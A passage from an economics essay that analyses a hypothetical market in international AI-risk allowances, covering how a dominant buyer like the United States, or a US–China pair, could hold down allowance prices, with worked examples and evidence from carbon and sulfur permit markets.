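| 75.3 | 0 | 24.7 | 75.3 | 0 |

The last row is Hahn's solution. But the price doesn't move until the United States has received 44.5 allowances, more than ten times its share by population. At that point, it has so few left to buy that it can afford a higher price.

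All of this assumes the buyer pays every seller the same price. If it could negotiate a separate price with each seller, it would also buy the last 12.3 allowances and pay each owner barely more than the allowance was worth at home, about 152 altogether. The waste would disappear, but the sellers would still gain almost nothing.

Laboratory evidence suggests that a dominant buyer may buy nearly as much as it would under competition when each deal can have its own price. In *Market Power in International Carbon Emissions Trading*, Carlén (2003) had students trade carbon permits on behalf of twelve countries, with the United States expected to make about 90 percent of the purchases. The market was a double auction, where anyone can post a bid or an offer at any time and prices can differ between deals. Standard theory predicted that the United States would buy around 30 percent less than under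 competition. In the eight usable trading periods, it bought 98 percent of the competitive amount on average, and closing prices were 96 percent of the competitive price. Traders achieved 95 percent of the possible gains from trade.

Carlén presents this as evidence against the usual worries about market power, but it only answers the worry about waste. The American trader earned 158 percent of its competitive profit on average, while the other countries earned only 62 percent of theirs, because many of the early deals were made at low prices. Eight periods is a small sample, and the American profit ranged from 101 to 270 percent. But Muller, Mestelman and colleagues (1999), in *Can auctions control market power in emissions trading markets*, ran 24 double-auction markets and also found that market power most often took the form of charging or paying different prices in different trades,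 and that single buyers did this most effectively.

Carlén's sellers were also protected against very low prices. If the price of a carbon permit falls far enough, a country that was selling will start to buy, because it can burn more fuel instead of paying to cut its emissions. This limits how low the price can go. Most owners of risk allowances would lack this protection because they would have no frontier developers to use the allowances.

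### Would anyone sell for almost nothing?

A government that compares a tiny payment with no payment at all will take the money. Real governments might see it differently.

A small state acting alone does not raise the lowest price worth accepting by refusing to sell as a tactic. Although the United States wants all 59 idle allowances and cannot replace one that its owner withholds, it will do without one that is too expensive. Suppose a small state demands 5 for its single spare allowance. If the United States has to pay every seller the same price, meeting this demand costs 5 × 59 = 295, but the allowance is worth only about 37. Refusal would work much better if many states did it together, but they would then be a cartel and no longer price-takers.

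Selling countries might also refuse a low offer out of pride. In an experiment called the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject a small share even though they then get nothing. A government that has to defend the sale in public might do the same, and its lowest acceptable price would then depend on what its voters found insulting. Nobody can say what that price would be, and it might fall after neighbouring countries had sold.

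The Kyoto Protocol offers a little evidence about how sellers react to very low prices. According to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* in ECO, a campaigners' newsletter, the price of national emission allowances fell from 13 euros in 2008 to less than half a euro in 2012. Russia, Ukraine and Poland, which had the largest surpluses, still insisted on their right to sell. But they may have been hoping the price would recover, as any state that can store its allowances might, so we can't tell whether they would have sold at that price.

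A better reason to refuse is that an unused allowance makes the world safer. So far an idle allowance has counted as worthless to its owner, but the owner could always retire it, that is, cancel it for good, so that nobody could ever impose that unit of risk. Suppose one allowance permits a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. For a country of 50 million people, selling it means an expected loss of 50 of its own citizens. If the government would spend $1 million to save a life, it shouldn't sell for less than $50 million. (Both the unit and the value of a life are invented.)

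The lowest price at which a government would sell its allowances depends on its country's population if it counts only the harm to its own citizens. India should demand about thirty times as much as a country with a thirtieth of its population, if both value each life equally. Small states would undercharge the most relative to the harm their sales do to the world.

Retiring an allowance also does not reduce total risk if allowances would be left over anyway. Under an import ceiling of 58, a state that cancels one of the 59 idle allowances makes room for another seller. A concerned government would then have no reason to hold out for a higher price, at least until enough others had cancelled their allowances. Perhaps few governments would think of retiring allowances at all. In the Kyoto case, PBL's *Too hot to handle?*, a study for climate negotiators by a Dutch government agency, discusses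 cancelling the surplus against Russia's will by having buyer countries restrict how it could be used.

Finally, a state might demand compensation for being exposed to the risk. This demand is reasonable, since exposure to the risk was the original argument for dividing the cap by population. But most of the risk would come from allowances that other states own or have already sold, and it would remain even if this state kept its own. Only the risk added by its own sale can raise the lowest price at which selling leaves it better off. Retiring the allowance would prevent that same harm, so the harm should be counted only once. A government that demands compensation for the risk from the whole cap may be making a fair demand, but it is in the same weak position as any other small state that refuses to sell.

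If every seller had the same lowest acceptable price, the example would change very little. The United States would still buy all 59 allowances as long as that price was below 37, paying a total of 295 at a price of 5 or 1,180 at a price of 20. The sellers would receive some money, but if the price only covered the added danger to their own citizens, they would be no better off than if they had kept the allowances. Above 37, market power would make no difference. At a lowest price of 50, for instance, the United States would buy 46 allowances whether or not it used its market power, because no seller would accept less.

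Differences between sellers matter more. India would have about 17 of the 59 idle allowances. Suppose it won't sell for less than 20 each, while everyone else accepts almost nothing. India's 17 are worth about 774 to the United States, far more than the 340 India wants for them. But if the United States has to pay every seller the same price, buying from India means paying 20 for all 59, or 1,180. It will therefore buy only the other 42, for almost nothing. It would buy India's as well only if India accepted less than about 13 each.

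The usual waste of monopsony can therefore return even though India's only use for its allowances is to retire them. The world forgoes a gain worth about 434, the difference between 774 and 340. It also runs 17 percent less risk than the cap allows, which many people in other countries would welcome. India's valuation of 20 includes only the harm to Indians, so the 434 overstates the world's loss, and there may be no loss at all.

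A price of almost zero is therefore an extreme case. More realistically, the buyer would pay the least the sellers would accept and keep nearly all the rest of the gain from the trade.

### Waste and unfair division

In an essay on buyer power, the antitrust lawyer Jacobson says that when a single buyer cuts its purchases to lower the price, resources go to the wrong uses and wealth moves from the sellers to the buyer. Only the first effect makes the world as a whole poorer, but people who object to monopsony often have both in mind.

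When the allowances are idle and sellers will take any price, only the second complaint applies. Hemphill and Rose (2018), a law review article on competition between buyers, defines classical monopsony as a buyer lowering the price by restricting its purchases. This case doesn't fit that definition, because the United States buys as much as it would under competition. When the sellers have some use of their own for the allowances, both complaints apply, but the sellers' loss of 1,607 is about seven times the waste of 228.

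The waste could be larger than these figures suggest if the buyer's power makes cheating more attractive. Chavez and Stranlund (2003), in *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, show that a dominant buyer has a stronger incentive to cheat than a price-taker does. When it buys a permit honestly, it pays for that permit and also pushes up the price of the others it buys. It avoids both costs by under-reporting. Inspectors can infer the incentive to cheat from the permit price in a competitive market, but not in one with a dominant buyer. In the version with own use, one more unit of risk is worth 37 to the United States, 50% more than under competition, but the market price is almost zero, so a fine based on that price would deter nobody.

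Chavez and Stranlund also find that Hahn's solution is usually not the cheapest once inspection costs are included, because the initial division of allowances affects how closely the regulator has to watch each trader. Inspecting frontier developers would probably cost far more than measuring a chimney's emissions.

Even so, the division of the money is the bigger problem for a scheme based on per-capita shares. Economists sometimes dismiss concerns about who gets the money because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Hemphill and Rose reject that view for competition law, which they say protects sellers as well as buyers. These concerns are even harder to dismiss here, because the shares were supposed to pay people for bearing a risk that others create. In the one-buyer case, the United States ends up with 63 allowances and pays almost nothing for them, which leaves it in practically the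 same position as if the negotiators had ignored population and given it all 63 at the start.

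## Whether a dominant buyer can keep the price down for years

In the one-period market, sellers of idle allowances take almost any offer because an unsold allowance is worthless once the period ends. If allowances stayed valid from year to year, a seller could turn down a low offer and wait for a better one. Waiting makes sense if the buyer is likely to raise its offer later, so whether the buyer can keep the price down depends largely on whether it can convince sellers that it won't.

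### Coase's argument in reverse

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, described the same difficulty for a dominant seller. He imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell part of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But once the first customers have paid, the owner can earn more by selling another part a little cheaper, and then another. Customers who foresee this won't pay the high price, so the owner has to start close to the competitive price. Economists call this prediction the Coase conjecture.

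With a dominant buyer, the price rises over time instead of falling. In the version of the one-buyer case where sellers have some use for their own allowances (all values invented), the United States stopped buying at 59 to keep the price near zero. Once it has paid for those, a higher price applies only to new purchases, so it would gain by buying another 7.4 at a price of 14.8. It would then gain by buying 3 more at 20.7, and further rounds would bring the price close to the competitive price of 24.7. States that expected these later rounds would not have sold for almost nothing in the first one.

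### When sellers use allowances themselves

Liski and Montero (2009), in *Market power in an exhaustible resource market*, calculate how much this problem weakens a large buyer of pollution permits that can be saved for later years. In their numerical example, one large polluter trades with many small ones, which together have the same costs and emissions as the large one. Without regulation, each side would emit 2 units a year. Each side receives 1 permit a year, and the regulator also hands out 5 extra permits at the start, which their owners can use at any time. The interest rate is 10 percent.

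Under perfect competition, the price starts at 0.449 and rises at the rate of interest. If it rose faster, owners would all want to hold their permits, and if it rose more slowly, they would all want to sell. After eight years the extra permits are gone and the price has reached 1, where it stays.

Liski and Montero then give all 5 extra permits either to the small polluters, so that the large polluter has to buy, or to the large polluter, so that it can sell.

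| | Opening price | Extra permits last | Added cost to all polluters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0.449 | 8.0 years | none |
| Dominant buyer | 0.429 | 8.5 years | 7% |
| Dominant seller | 0.694 | 9.5 years | 28% |

The buyer lowers the opening price by only about 4 percent, while the seller raises it by 55 percent. In Hahn's one-period model, a buyer and a seller with these costs would do equal damage.

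The buyer would do better if it could commit to buying only once. It would then buy 1.79 of the extra permits, compared with 2.5 under competition, and the opening price would be about 0.40. But it would run out of permits after 6.6 years. Cutting each further unit of emissions would then cost it 1, while permits would sell for about 0.77, so it would return to the market. The small polluters expect this, so they keep more of their permits at the start and the price never falls to 0.40.

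A large seller does not have this problem, because it can release its permits slowly and still want to follow that plan later. Polluters use up their permits and need new ones every year, unlike Coase's customers, who buy land once. The seller also still owns the permits it holds back, so a price cut would reduce what it earns on all of them. A buyer can hold the price down only by delaying purchases, and in the meantime it has to cut its own emissions, which costs more than buying permits would. Small polluters respond to the low price by using more permits, which brings forward the shortage the buyer was trying to delay.

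Liski and Montero conclude that moving permits from a large participant to small ones makes market power less likely. In Hahn's model, the same change can replace a powerful seller with a powerful buyer. Liski and Montero's result is encouraging for per-capita shares, which would make the United States a buyer, because a large buyer has less market power than a large seller if allowances can be saved for later use.

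It also matters whether a state will be a buyer or a seller over the whole life of the scheme, not only in its first year. China, for example, might have a few allowances to spare at first but expect to need more later. If unused allowances stayed valid, China could save its surplus and would count as a buyer in this model from the start.

### Idle allowances and safer methods

The small polluters in this example use permits themselves, but most owners of risk allowances would not. This difference seems to let the buyer keep the price down after all. Once the United States has bought all 59 idle allowances, there are none left for it to buy, so sellers have no reason to wait for a higher offer later.

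Liski and Montero (2009), in *On Coase and Hotelling*, study a similar case, in which a single importer buys a resource such as oil from owners who have no use for it themselves. They find that the owners can still get a good price if the importer will eventually switch to a substitute. Suppose the substitute for one barrel of oil costs 100. The importer will pay that once the oil runs out, so the owner of the last barrel can wait until then and charge 100 too. Every other owner could also wait, so none will sell today for less than the present value of 100 received on that date. If the oil will run out in 20 years and the interest rate is 5 percent, that value is about 37.

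The importer can lower today's price by making the oil last longer. Let *q* be the amount it buys each year, *Q* the amount still in the sellers' hands, *p* the price and *r* the interest rate. If the importer buys one unit less, the stock lasts 1/*q* of a year longer. Each year of delay lowers the price by about *rp*, and the saving applies to all *Q* units it has yet to buy. It therefore cuts its purchases until the value of one more unit is

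*B*′(*q*) = *p* + *rpQ*/*q*.

The last term is smaller in the model where sellers also pollute. Their own use shrinks the stock too, so the buyer delays the shortage by less when it buys one unit less. The buyer therefore has more power when the sellers' allowances would otherwise sit idle than it has in that model.

Liski and Montero illustrate their result with an importer whose yearly gain is the logarithm of its consumption. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a substitute that costs 100 (both invented), their equations give the prices below. The first column shows how many years the stock would last if the importer used it as slowly as it will later use the substitute.

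| Size of stock | Opening price, competition | Opening price, dominant buyer | Switch to substitute, competition | Switch to substitute, dominant buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67 | 62 | after 8 years | after 10 years |
| 20 years | 50 | 41 | after 14 years | after 18 years |
| 40 years | 33 | 24 | after 22 years | after 29 years |

The buyer clearly has more power here than in the permit example, especially when the stock is large. But this importer never lowers the opening price by more than half, which is far better for the sellers than the one-period case.

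There are two extreme cases. If nobody discounted the future, the owners could wait as long as it took and would receive the full 100 from the start. If the importer had nothing to gain from the substitute, it could put off buying the last of the oil forever, and the price would collapse.

For AI risk, the substitute would be a safer way of doing the same work. A developer needs one fewer allowance for each unit of estimated risk it removes from a project, perhaps by testing a model for longer or isolating it better during training. If removing a unit costs 100, an American company won't pay more than 100 for an allowance. A cheaper method would lower this ceiling, so states would earn less from selling idle allowances after a breakthrough in AI safety, though their citizens would be safer.

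Nobody knows whether such methods exist in the quantity the model requires. Liski and Montero assume the importer can buy as much of the substitute as it wants at a fixed price, but safety work probably gets more expensive as developers run out of simple improvements, and for some projects no amount of it may be enough. Developers would also have to persuade the regulator that a new method really lowers the risk. Liski and Montero mention other research in which the substitute takes time to build, which gives the buyer considerably more bargaining power. New safety methods would probably take years to develop too.

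A more serious difficulty is that oil runs out, while an international body could issue 100 new allowances every year. Another 59 idle allowances would then come onto the market each year. A state that had kept last year's allowances would face more competitors, and the United States could hold the price close to zero year after year by capping its imports slightly below the new supply. Waiting for the substitute makes most sense if the cap on allowances falls to zero or close to it, because sellers can then expect the United States to run out. Negotiators might choose such a cap if they wanted to phase out dangerous methods.

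### Allowances that expire

If allowances expire every year, the buyer doesn't need to promise anything about the future. Sellers cannot carry an allowance into next year's market, so the one-period result applies each year. A monopolist that rents out a durable good is in a similar position, because its customers must return each period. EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, explains that under reasonable assumptions such a monopolist earns more from renting than from selling.

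Expiry therefore favours a dominant buyer. If allowances can be saved for later years, sellers benefit because they can wait for a shortage, provided one is coming. A single large seller, or a group acting as one, would benefit even more than small sellers.

An allowance with a longer but limited life would fall somewhere in between. Karp (1996) argues in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* that a dominant seller recovers some of its power if its goods wear out. An allowance that expires after five years loses its value all at once, but it would similarly limit how long its owner could wait to sell. If the United States were going to switch to safer methods in 18 years, the owner of a five-year allowance could not hold out until then.

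Sellers also have to be able to afford to wait. Liski and Montero use the same interest rate for everyone, but many governments with idle allowances pay far more to borrow than the United States does. In the 20-year row of the table, a government that discounts at 5 percent values the future sale at 41 today, while one that discounts at 15 percent values it at 7. If the rules allowed it, traders with cheaper credit could buy and hold allowances, and competition between them would raise the price. But the United States could also use its cheap credit to buy up the stock early. Sellers and traders would also have to believe that the scheme would last, since a saved allowance is worthless if the agreement collapses or the largest buyer leaves.

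Saving allowances also has a disadvantage for safety. Total risk over the years stays within the sum of the annual caps, but a state that had saved allowances for ten years could use all of them at once and push that year's risk far above the cap.

### Evidence from other markets

Real monopolists seem to be better at keeping prices high than Coase's argument predicts. *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Tabarrok, describes his and Groseclose's test of this argument on e-book prices. Copies cost very little to produce and publishers can change prices quickly, so under Coase's argument prices should fall to the cost of a copy almost immediately. Tabarrok and Groseclose estimated that cost from the prices of books whose copyright had expired. They found that e-books still under copyright started well above it, kept selling over many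 periods and did not get steadily cheaper.

Tabarrok thinks firms can simply commit to a price, though he admits this is more a hunch than a worked-out theory. If he is right, a government might also be able to commit, for example with a law that limits purchases for ten years, but a later government could repeal it. Groseclose prefers the explanation that some customers give up waiting and do something else, such as borrowing the book from a library. They never return, so the seller gains little by lowering its price later. Similarly, a government might retire its allowances when it gets a low offer. The states still in the market would be the ones willing to sell cheaply, so the buyer would have little reason to raise its price.

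A dominant buyer might also use long-term contracts to keep the price down. In *Smart contracts and the Coase conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis Harris and Szentes analyse a seller that can write a contract covering later periods but may replace it in any of them. The seller still keeps more of the gain than Coase's argument implies, however patient the two sides are. An AI power might sign similar contracts with its suppliers, but the paper deals with one seller and one customer, and the result could differ in a market with many sellers.

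For permits themselves, the best evidence comes from the American market for sulfur dioxide, where power companies could save allowances for later years. American Electric Power, Southern Company, FirstEnergy and Allegheny Power together received 43 percent of the allowances for 1995–99. By the end of 1999, they had been given about 5.3 million more than they had used. Their allocations then fell, and by 2003 only 1.1 million of this surplus was left. Liski and Montero projected that the four firms would be about 6 million short by 2012. Despite their early surplus, all four were therefore buyers over the whole period, which in the theory leaves them with little market power.

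American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million allowances by the end of 2000, and Southern Company about 1.5 million. These sales also suggest that neither company was trying to hold the price down. A buyer with that aim would not sell any allowances, since selling would bring the shortage closer.

Liski and Montero warn that this is "by no means a test" of market power, because they had no reliable estimates of each company's cost of reducing emissions. They rely on their own theory to conclude that the companies had little power, so the result cannot also confirm the theory. Ellerman and Montero (2007) provide more independent support. According to Montero, their study found that total emissions from 1995 to 2003 were reasonably close to those in a simulation of perfect competition.

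Even if the sulfur market was fully competitive, it is a weak guide to a market with one or two great powers. The largest of the four companies had less than 14 percent of the early allowances, while the United States would make nearly all the purchases of risk allowances or split them with China. The other power companies also needed allowances for their own plants, so few of their allowances were idle, whereas most risk allowances would be. No power company could tax its rivals' purchases or pass a law to make its promises believable.

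Power stations also had a proven alternative to buying sulfur allowances. Scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas, could remove up to 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The owner of a saved allowance could use the cost of a scrubber to estimate what the allowance would be worth once the stock of saved allowances ran out. Owners of risk allowances would have to guess what safer AI methods would cost and whether they would work.

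## Two rival buyers: holding the price down together or outbidding each other

A single buyer can get idle allowances for almost nothing because their owners have nobody else to sell to. With two buyers, the owners can also sell to China. If both buyers take the price as given, it settles at 46.7, and the sellers receive about 2,753 for their 59 idle allowances. As before, all values in the example are invented.

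Both governments would rather pay less. To lower the price, each could limit its purchases for its own benefit. They could also fall into a pattern of low bids without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion, or openly form a buyers' cartel, much as the G7 countries did when they capped the price of Russian oil. But each government may also want to keep the other from getting allowances, which is a reason to buy more.

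### Restraint without an agreement

*Market Power in a System of Tradeable CO2 Quotas* (Westskog, 1996) models a carbon market between countries. Each large country decides how many permits to buy or sell, taking the other large countries' decisions as given, while small countries accept the market price. This approach goes back to Cournot's 1838 study of two rival sellers. Each large buyer follows Hahn's rule, weighing the benefit of each extra allowance against having to pay more for all the others it buys.

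When the United States buys one more allowance, the price rises for China too, but Washington has no reason to count China's extra cost. Two buyers who act separately therefore usually hold back less than one buyer would. In the earlier version where the sellers' own uses were worth only 10 − *q*/2, a lone American buyer bought 62.75 allowances at about 1.9. If China also buys and each country limits its purchases independently, together they buy all 79 of the sellers' allowances at a price of 10, still far below the competitive price of 33.3.

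If the sellers have only idle allowances to offer, a second buyer may not help them. Suppose Washington limits its imports to 49 allowances and Beijing limits its own to 9. The sellers can then sell only 58 of their 59, and the price falls to almost zero, as it did under a single American limit of 58. Neither government gains by loosening its limit. If Washington raised its limit to 51, the two limits would total 60, more than the sellers have, and the price would jump to 46. The United States would get 50 allowances for 2,300 instead of 49 for almost nothing. If Beijing raised its limit to 11 instead, it would get 10 allowances for 460.

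This can work without the two governments promising each other anything. Limits other than 49 and 9 will also hold, as long as they add up to slightly less than 59 and the United States gets at least about 27 and China at least 2. But the governments may well disagree about the split, and if both insist on a large share, their limits will add up to more than 59 and the price will jump.

The result also depends on governments choosing quantities. If each government instead announced a price and bought as much as it wanted at that price, the two would outbid each other and push the price up towards the competitive level. For example, if both offered 1, China could offer 2 and buy 32 allowances, and the United States would then offer 3. The price might not stay near the competitive level, because once China had bought all it wanted at a high price, the United States could lower its offer and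 buy the remaining allowances for almost nothing.

Montero doubts that Cournot's approach predicts much when the small traders hardly react to the price. In his example, there is a negligible group of small traders and two equally large polluters, one of which starts with far more permits. Under Cournot's approach, the two large polluters trade almost nothing with each other, even though a negotiated deal would halve the total cost of cutting pollution. Montero also discusses a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is strategic and submits a schedule of how much it would trade at each price. Buyers understate what they want and fewer permits change hands, but the price always equals the competitive one. Montero thinks this is partly because the model restricts the shape of the schedules. He expects that less restricted schedules would make many outcomes possible, including perfect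 competition.

### Low bids in an auction

The sellers could pool their allowances and auction them. In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many units it would buy at each price, and all winners pay the same price per unit. This seems like a good way to make two rivals compete.

Wilson (1979), in *Auctions of Shares*, showed that bidders in such an auction can end up paying very little without talking to each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) draws two main lessons from his model. First, a bidder who offers more for an extra unit may raise the price it pays for all its other units, so it bids less than the extra unit is worth. Second, because bidders can choose among so many schedules, several outcomes can be stable, including some that leave the seller with very little.

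Klemperer (2002) explains how bids can enforce a low price. Each bidder offers very high prices for any quantity smaller than its expected share. Bidders pay those high prices only if a rival tries to take more than its own share, and then all of them do.

Suppose the United States expects to win 49.3 allowances and China 9.7, the same as under competition. Each bids almost nothing for the last allowance in its share, 5 for the one before, 10 for the one before that, and so on, up to what the allowance is worth to it. Together they want exactly 59 allowances at a price close to zero, so that is the price. Winning one more would cost China about 53, because it would have to push the price up to 5 for all of its 10.7 allowances, and the extra allowance is worth only 46 to it. The United States would have to pay about 250 for one more allowance, which is also worth about 46 to it.

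Each bidder has to guess correctly what share the other expects, which may be hard in a first auction but gets easier when the same two bidders meet every year. Montero points out that the same auction can also end with honest bidding at the competitive price, so Wilson's result doesn't mean that the price must be low.

The problem also arises outside Wilson's model. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) find that uniform-price auctions often have outcomes in which bidders underbid for their second unit and therefore pay very low prices. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) finds that bidders lower their bids by different amounts on different units, so the units generally don't all go to those who value them most.

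Later research is somewhat more reassuring for sellers. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, uncertainty or a rule that bids must move in large enough steps can eliminate many of the low-price outcomes. In real auctions of electricity and government bonds, participants shade their bids, and those with larger market shares shade them more. The effect is small in bond markets. In electricity auctions, where the bidders are sellers, markups are usually small when spare capacity is plentiful but much larger when capacity is tight. Neither market usually depends on just two bidders, so I would not take much comfort from the bond results. The sellers could also choose auction rules that make low bids less attractive.

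### Import ceilings that nobody meant as a cartel

Governments can also form something like a buyers' cartel by accident. The Kyoto Protocol allowed countries to trade emission permits only as a supplement to their own cuts. The European Union wanted to turn this rule into a numerical ceiling on permit imports, so that rich countries would have to cut some emissions at home. Ellerman and Sue Wing simulated the ceiling's effects for 2010 with an economic model of the industrialised countries.

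A ceiling reduces the number of permits that importers can buy, so exporters lower their price. An importer under the ceiling has to make some expensive extra cuts at home, but it pays less for every permit it still imports. As long as the ceiling is fairly mild, the importer saves more on permits than it spends on the extra cuts. An earlier study had dismissed talk of monopsony because the ceilings did not come from buyers trying to exploit their power. Ellerman and Sue Wing reply that intent does not affect the price. The published version of their article compares the ceilings' effects to those of a buyers' cartel.

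Without ceilings, a permit in their main simulation costs $94 per tonne of carbon. Trade saves about $70 billion in total, of which some $37 billion goes to the exporters in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The results change as the ceiling gets stricter:

| Share of its required cut that each importer must make at home | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 53% | No effect, because importers would do this much anyway |
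| 70% | Importers gain the most |
| 80% | Price collapses and exporters gain almost nothing |
| Above about 85% | Importers as a group are worse off than under free trade |

The collapse at 80 percent comes from the exporters' hot air. The importers need to cut 1,112 million tonnes, so at 80 percent they may import about 222 million. The exporters have 247 million tonnes of hot air, more than the importers may buy. Ellerman and Sue Wing note that the price is not well defined at this point, and they assume a token price of one dollar per million tonnes. At the free-trade price, the hot air would have been worth about $23 billion, and all of that value goes to the importers.

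These figures depend heavily on the forecast. With slower growth in emissions, the free-trade price is only $35, exporters have more hot air, and importers want to buy a larger share of what they need, so a given ceiling is more likely to bind. Other simulations had already found that the United States would have benefited from the ceilings even though it opposed them, while the European Union would have gained less or nothing.

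In the Kyoto simulation, hot air was only part of what exporters could sell, so the price collapsed only under a strict ceiling. In the two-buyer case, only idle allowances are for sale, so even the mildest joint ceiling is enough to make the price collapse.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could have respectable reasons to agree on such ceilings. They might want their developers to reduce risk through safety work instead of buying more allowances. The ceilings would also leave some allowances unused, which would make everyone safer.

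But the two governments could get the same safety benefit in a way much better for the sellers. Suppose they want to reduce total risk by 10 units. If they limit their combined imports to 49 allowances, 10 of the 59 stay unsold and the price falls to almost zero. If the international body cancels 10 idle allowances instead, risk falls by the same amount, but the price rises to 53.3 and the owners of the other 49 receive about 2,613. Selling states would have good reason to ask why the buyers preferred import ceilings to a lower cap.

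Other buyers could undermine the agreement. Ellerman and Sue Wing find that importers without a ceiling buy more when the price falls, which pushes it partly back up. The Gulf states, South Korea and perhaps Europe could do the same here. The price would recover unless the American and Chinese ceilings left more allowances unsold than these buyers wanted.

*Buyer Cartels* (Ghosal 2021) examines when a cartel of this kind can last. In its model, each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. If there are ten of each, the buyers can pay one of their own to stay away. The ten sellers then compete for nine buyers, and the buyers capture nearly all the gains from trade. This requires payments between members and, ideally, a way to stop outsiders from taking the absent buyer's place. If the cartel can't exclude outsiders, it is stable only when the departure of any one member would make it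 collapse. Otherwise, members are better off leaving, because they still get the low price without helping to pay for it.

A cartel of two passes this test, since it ends as soon as either member leaves. The United States and China would not need to pay anyone to stay away, because each could keep buying what it would have bought under competition. They might still use side payments to settle a dispute over the split.

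The remaining danger is cheating. Suppose the two governments have agreed to offer almost nothing, with 49.3 allowances for the United States and 9.7 for China. If China secretly offers 2 and buys 32, it gains about 480 in that year, but the United States would see the purchase in the central registry. If the United States responded by bidding freely from then on, China would have to pay about 450 a year for allowances that had cost it almost nothing, which would cancel its gain in little more than a year. The United States has even less reason to cheat, because it would gain about 290 once and then lose about 2,300 a year.

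If sellers could save their allowances for later years, a group of buyers would face the same difficulty as a single buyer, and Montero sees no obvious way for them to avoid it.

The two buyers might also cooperate on more than the price of allowances. *Collusive Allocation of Tradeable Pollution Permits* shows that rival companies may use permit trade to coordinate how much they produce. Customers would object to companies doing this, but many people would see it as arms control if the United States and China used allowances to coordinate how much dangerous AI they developed.

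### Buying to hold back a rival

A buyer may also want the price to be high. Salop and Scheffman argued in 1983 that a company can profit by raising a cost it shares with its competitors, if the increase hurts them more. In 1989 Misiolek and Elder applied the idea to pollution permits. A dominant company that holds extra permits leaves fewer for its rivals. They then produce less, and the dominant company can charge more for its own product.

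Carlén (2002), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, models this motive as an "exclusionary value" that the company adds to what a permit is worth for its own use. Following Misiolek and Elder, Carlén says the strategy works best when the company's trades strongly affect the permit price, its rivals' output depends heavily on that price, and customers have few alternatives. A large buyer usually has an incentive to buy too few permits. The exclusionary value counteracts that incentive, so it can reduce the waste from market power or replace it with waste from buying too many. Regulators cannot remove this motive just by changing the initial allocation.

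A state's denial value is what it would pay to keep an allowance from its rival, apart from any use of its own. Raising the price alone would be a poor way for the United States to hurt China. The United States buys about five times as many allowances, so each increase of 1 in the price costs it 49 and China 10. Washington would instead care about how many allowances China ends up with.

The table adds denial values to the two-buyer case, assuming that both sides still take the price as given:

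| American denial value | Chinese denial value | Price | United States buys | China buys | Sellers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 9.7 | 2,753 |
| 10 | 0 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 6.3 | 3,147 |
| 10 | 10 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 9.7 | 3,343 |
| 29 | 0 | 66 | 59 | 0 | 3,894 |

If both buyers have a denial value of 10, each is willing to pay 10 more for every allowance. The price rises by 10 and both buy as many as before, so neither keeps any allowances from the other. The sellers gain 10 on each of the 59 allowances sold, or 590 in total.

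If only the United States has a denial value, it takes allowances away from China. The first allowance China would buy is worth 66 to China. The United States values its sixty-third allowance at 37 for its own use, so a denial value of 29 raises its bid to 66, and China buys none.

The United States pays about 1,592 more than it would if it placed no value on denying allowances to China, and it gets 9.7 more allowances. These are worth about 404 to its developers, so the net cost of denying them to China is about 1,187, or 123 each. The United States values that denial at only 29 each. It overpays because, as a price-taker, it ignores how its own bids raise the price of every allowance it buys. This could happen if Washington gave American companies a subsidy of 29 for each imported allowance and let them bid against each other.

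A government that took its effect on the price into account would be more careful. If China remained a price-taker, the United States would buy all 59 allowances only if its denial value were at least about 147. At a denial value of about 99, its wish to hold China back would offset its wish to save money, and it would buy the competitive amount of 49.3.

With no denial value, if only the United States held back, it would buy just 29.6 allowances, at a price of 7.2, and China would buy the other 29.4. Counting their initial allowances, China would then have 46 and the United States 34. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting this to save money.

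### Evidence from permit markets

Montero doubts that raising rivals' costs changes permit trade much. He builds a model in which one large company can influence both the permit price and the price of its product. The company has a reason to keep more permits, because this raises its rivals' costs. But it also cuts its own production to raise the product price, so it needs fewer permits. Selling permits also lowers their price less than usual, because the small companies use some of them to expand production. In Montero's numerical example, these effects cancel out, and the company trades as many permits as it would if it had no power over the price of its product. He acknowledges that this result is partly due to the numbers he chose.

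His argument is also weaker for states that are security rivals. A company cuts its own output because scarcity lets it charge more, but a state that wants to stay ahead in AI has no similar reason to slow its own developers down.

Laboratory evidence on exclusion is mixed. In early experiments by Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, dominant companies seemed to use permits to hold back their rivals, much as the theory predicts. Carlén objects that participants had to obtain permits before producing anything, and so before they knew what price their product would fetch. In most real schemes, companies hand in permits after they have polluted.

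Carlén ran three sessions with students who traded permits and electricity at the same time. One electricity producer received all ten permits at the start. The exclusion theory predicted that it would keep nine and that the permit price would reach 180, compared with 105 to 110 under competition. By the last period of the first two sessions, the producer kept only six, and permits closed at 108 and 100. It appeared to use its power in the electricity market by producing less. Three sessions are not many, and the dominant trader could exclude rivals by refusing to sell, whereas a dominant buyer would have to pay to exclude them.

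The best-known case outside the laboratory is the market for nitrogen oxide permits in Southern California. Nearly a quarter of the permits went to plants that sold power into the California electricity market, where some companies could push up prices. Montero reports that Kolstad and Wolak (2008) found that electricity generators used unusually high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids for their power. A high bid could raise the price of all the electricity a generator sold. The generators may have expected a regulator to ask them later to justify their bids by their costs, which an expensive permit would help them do.

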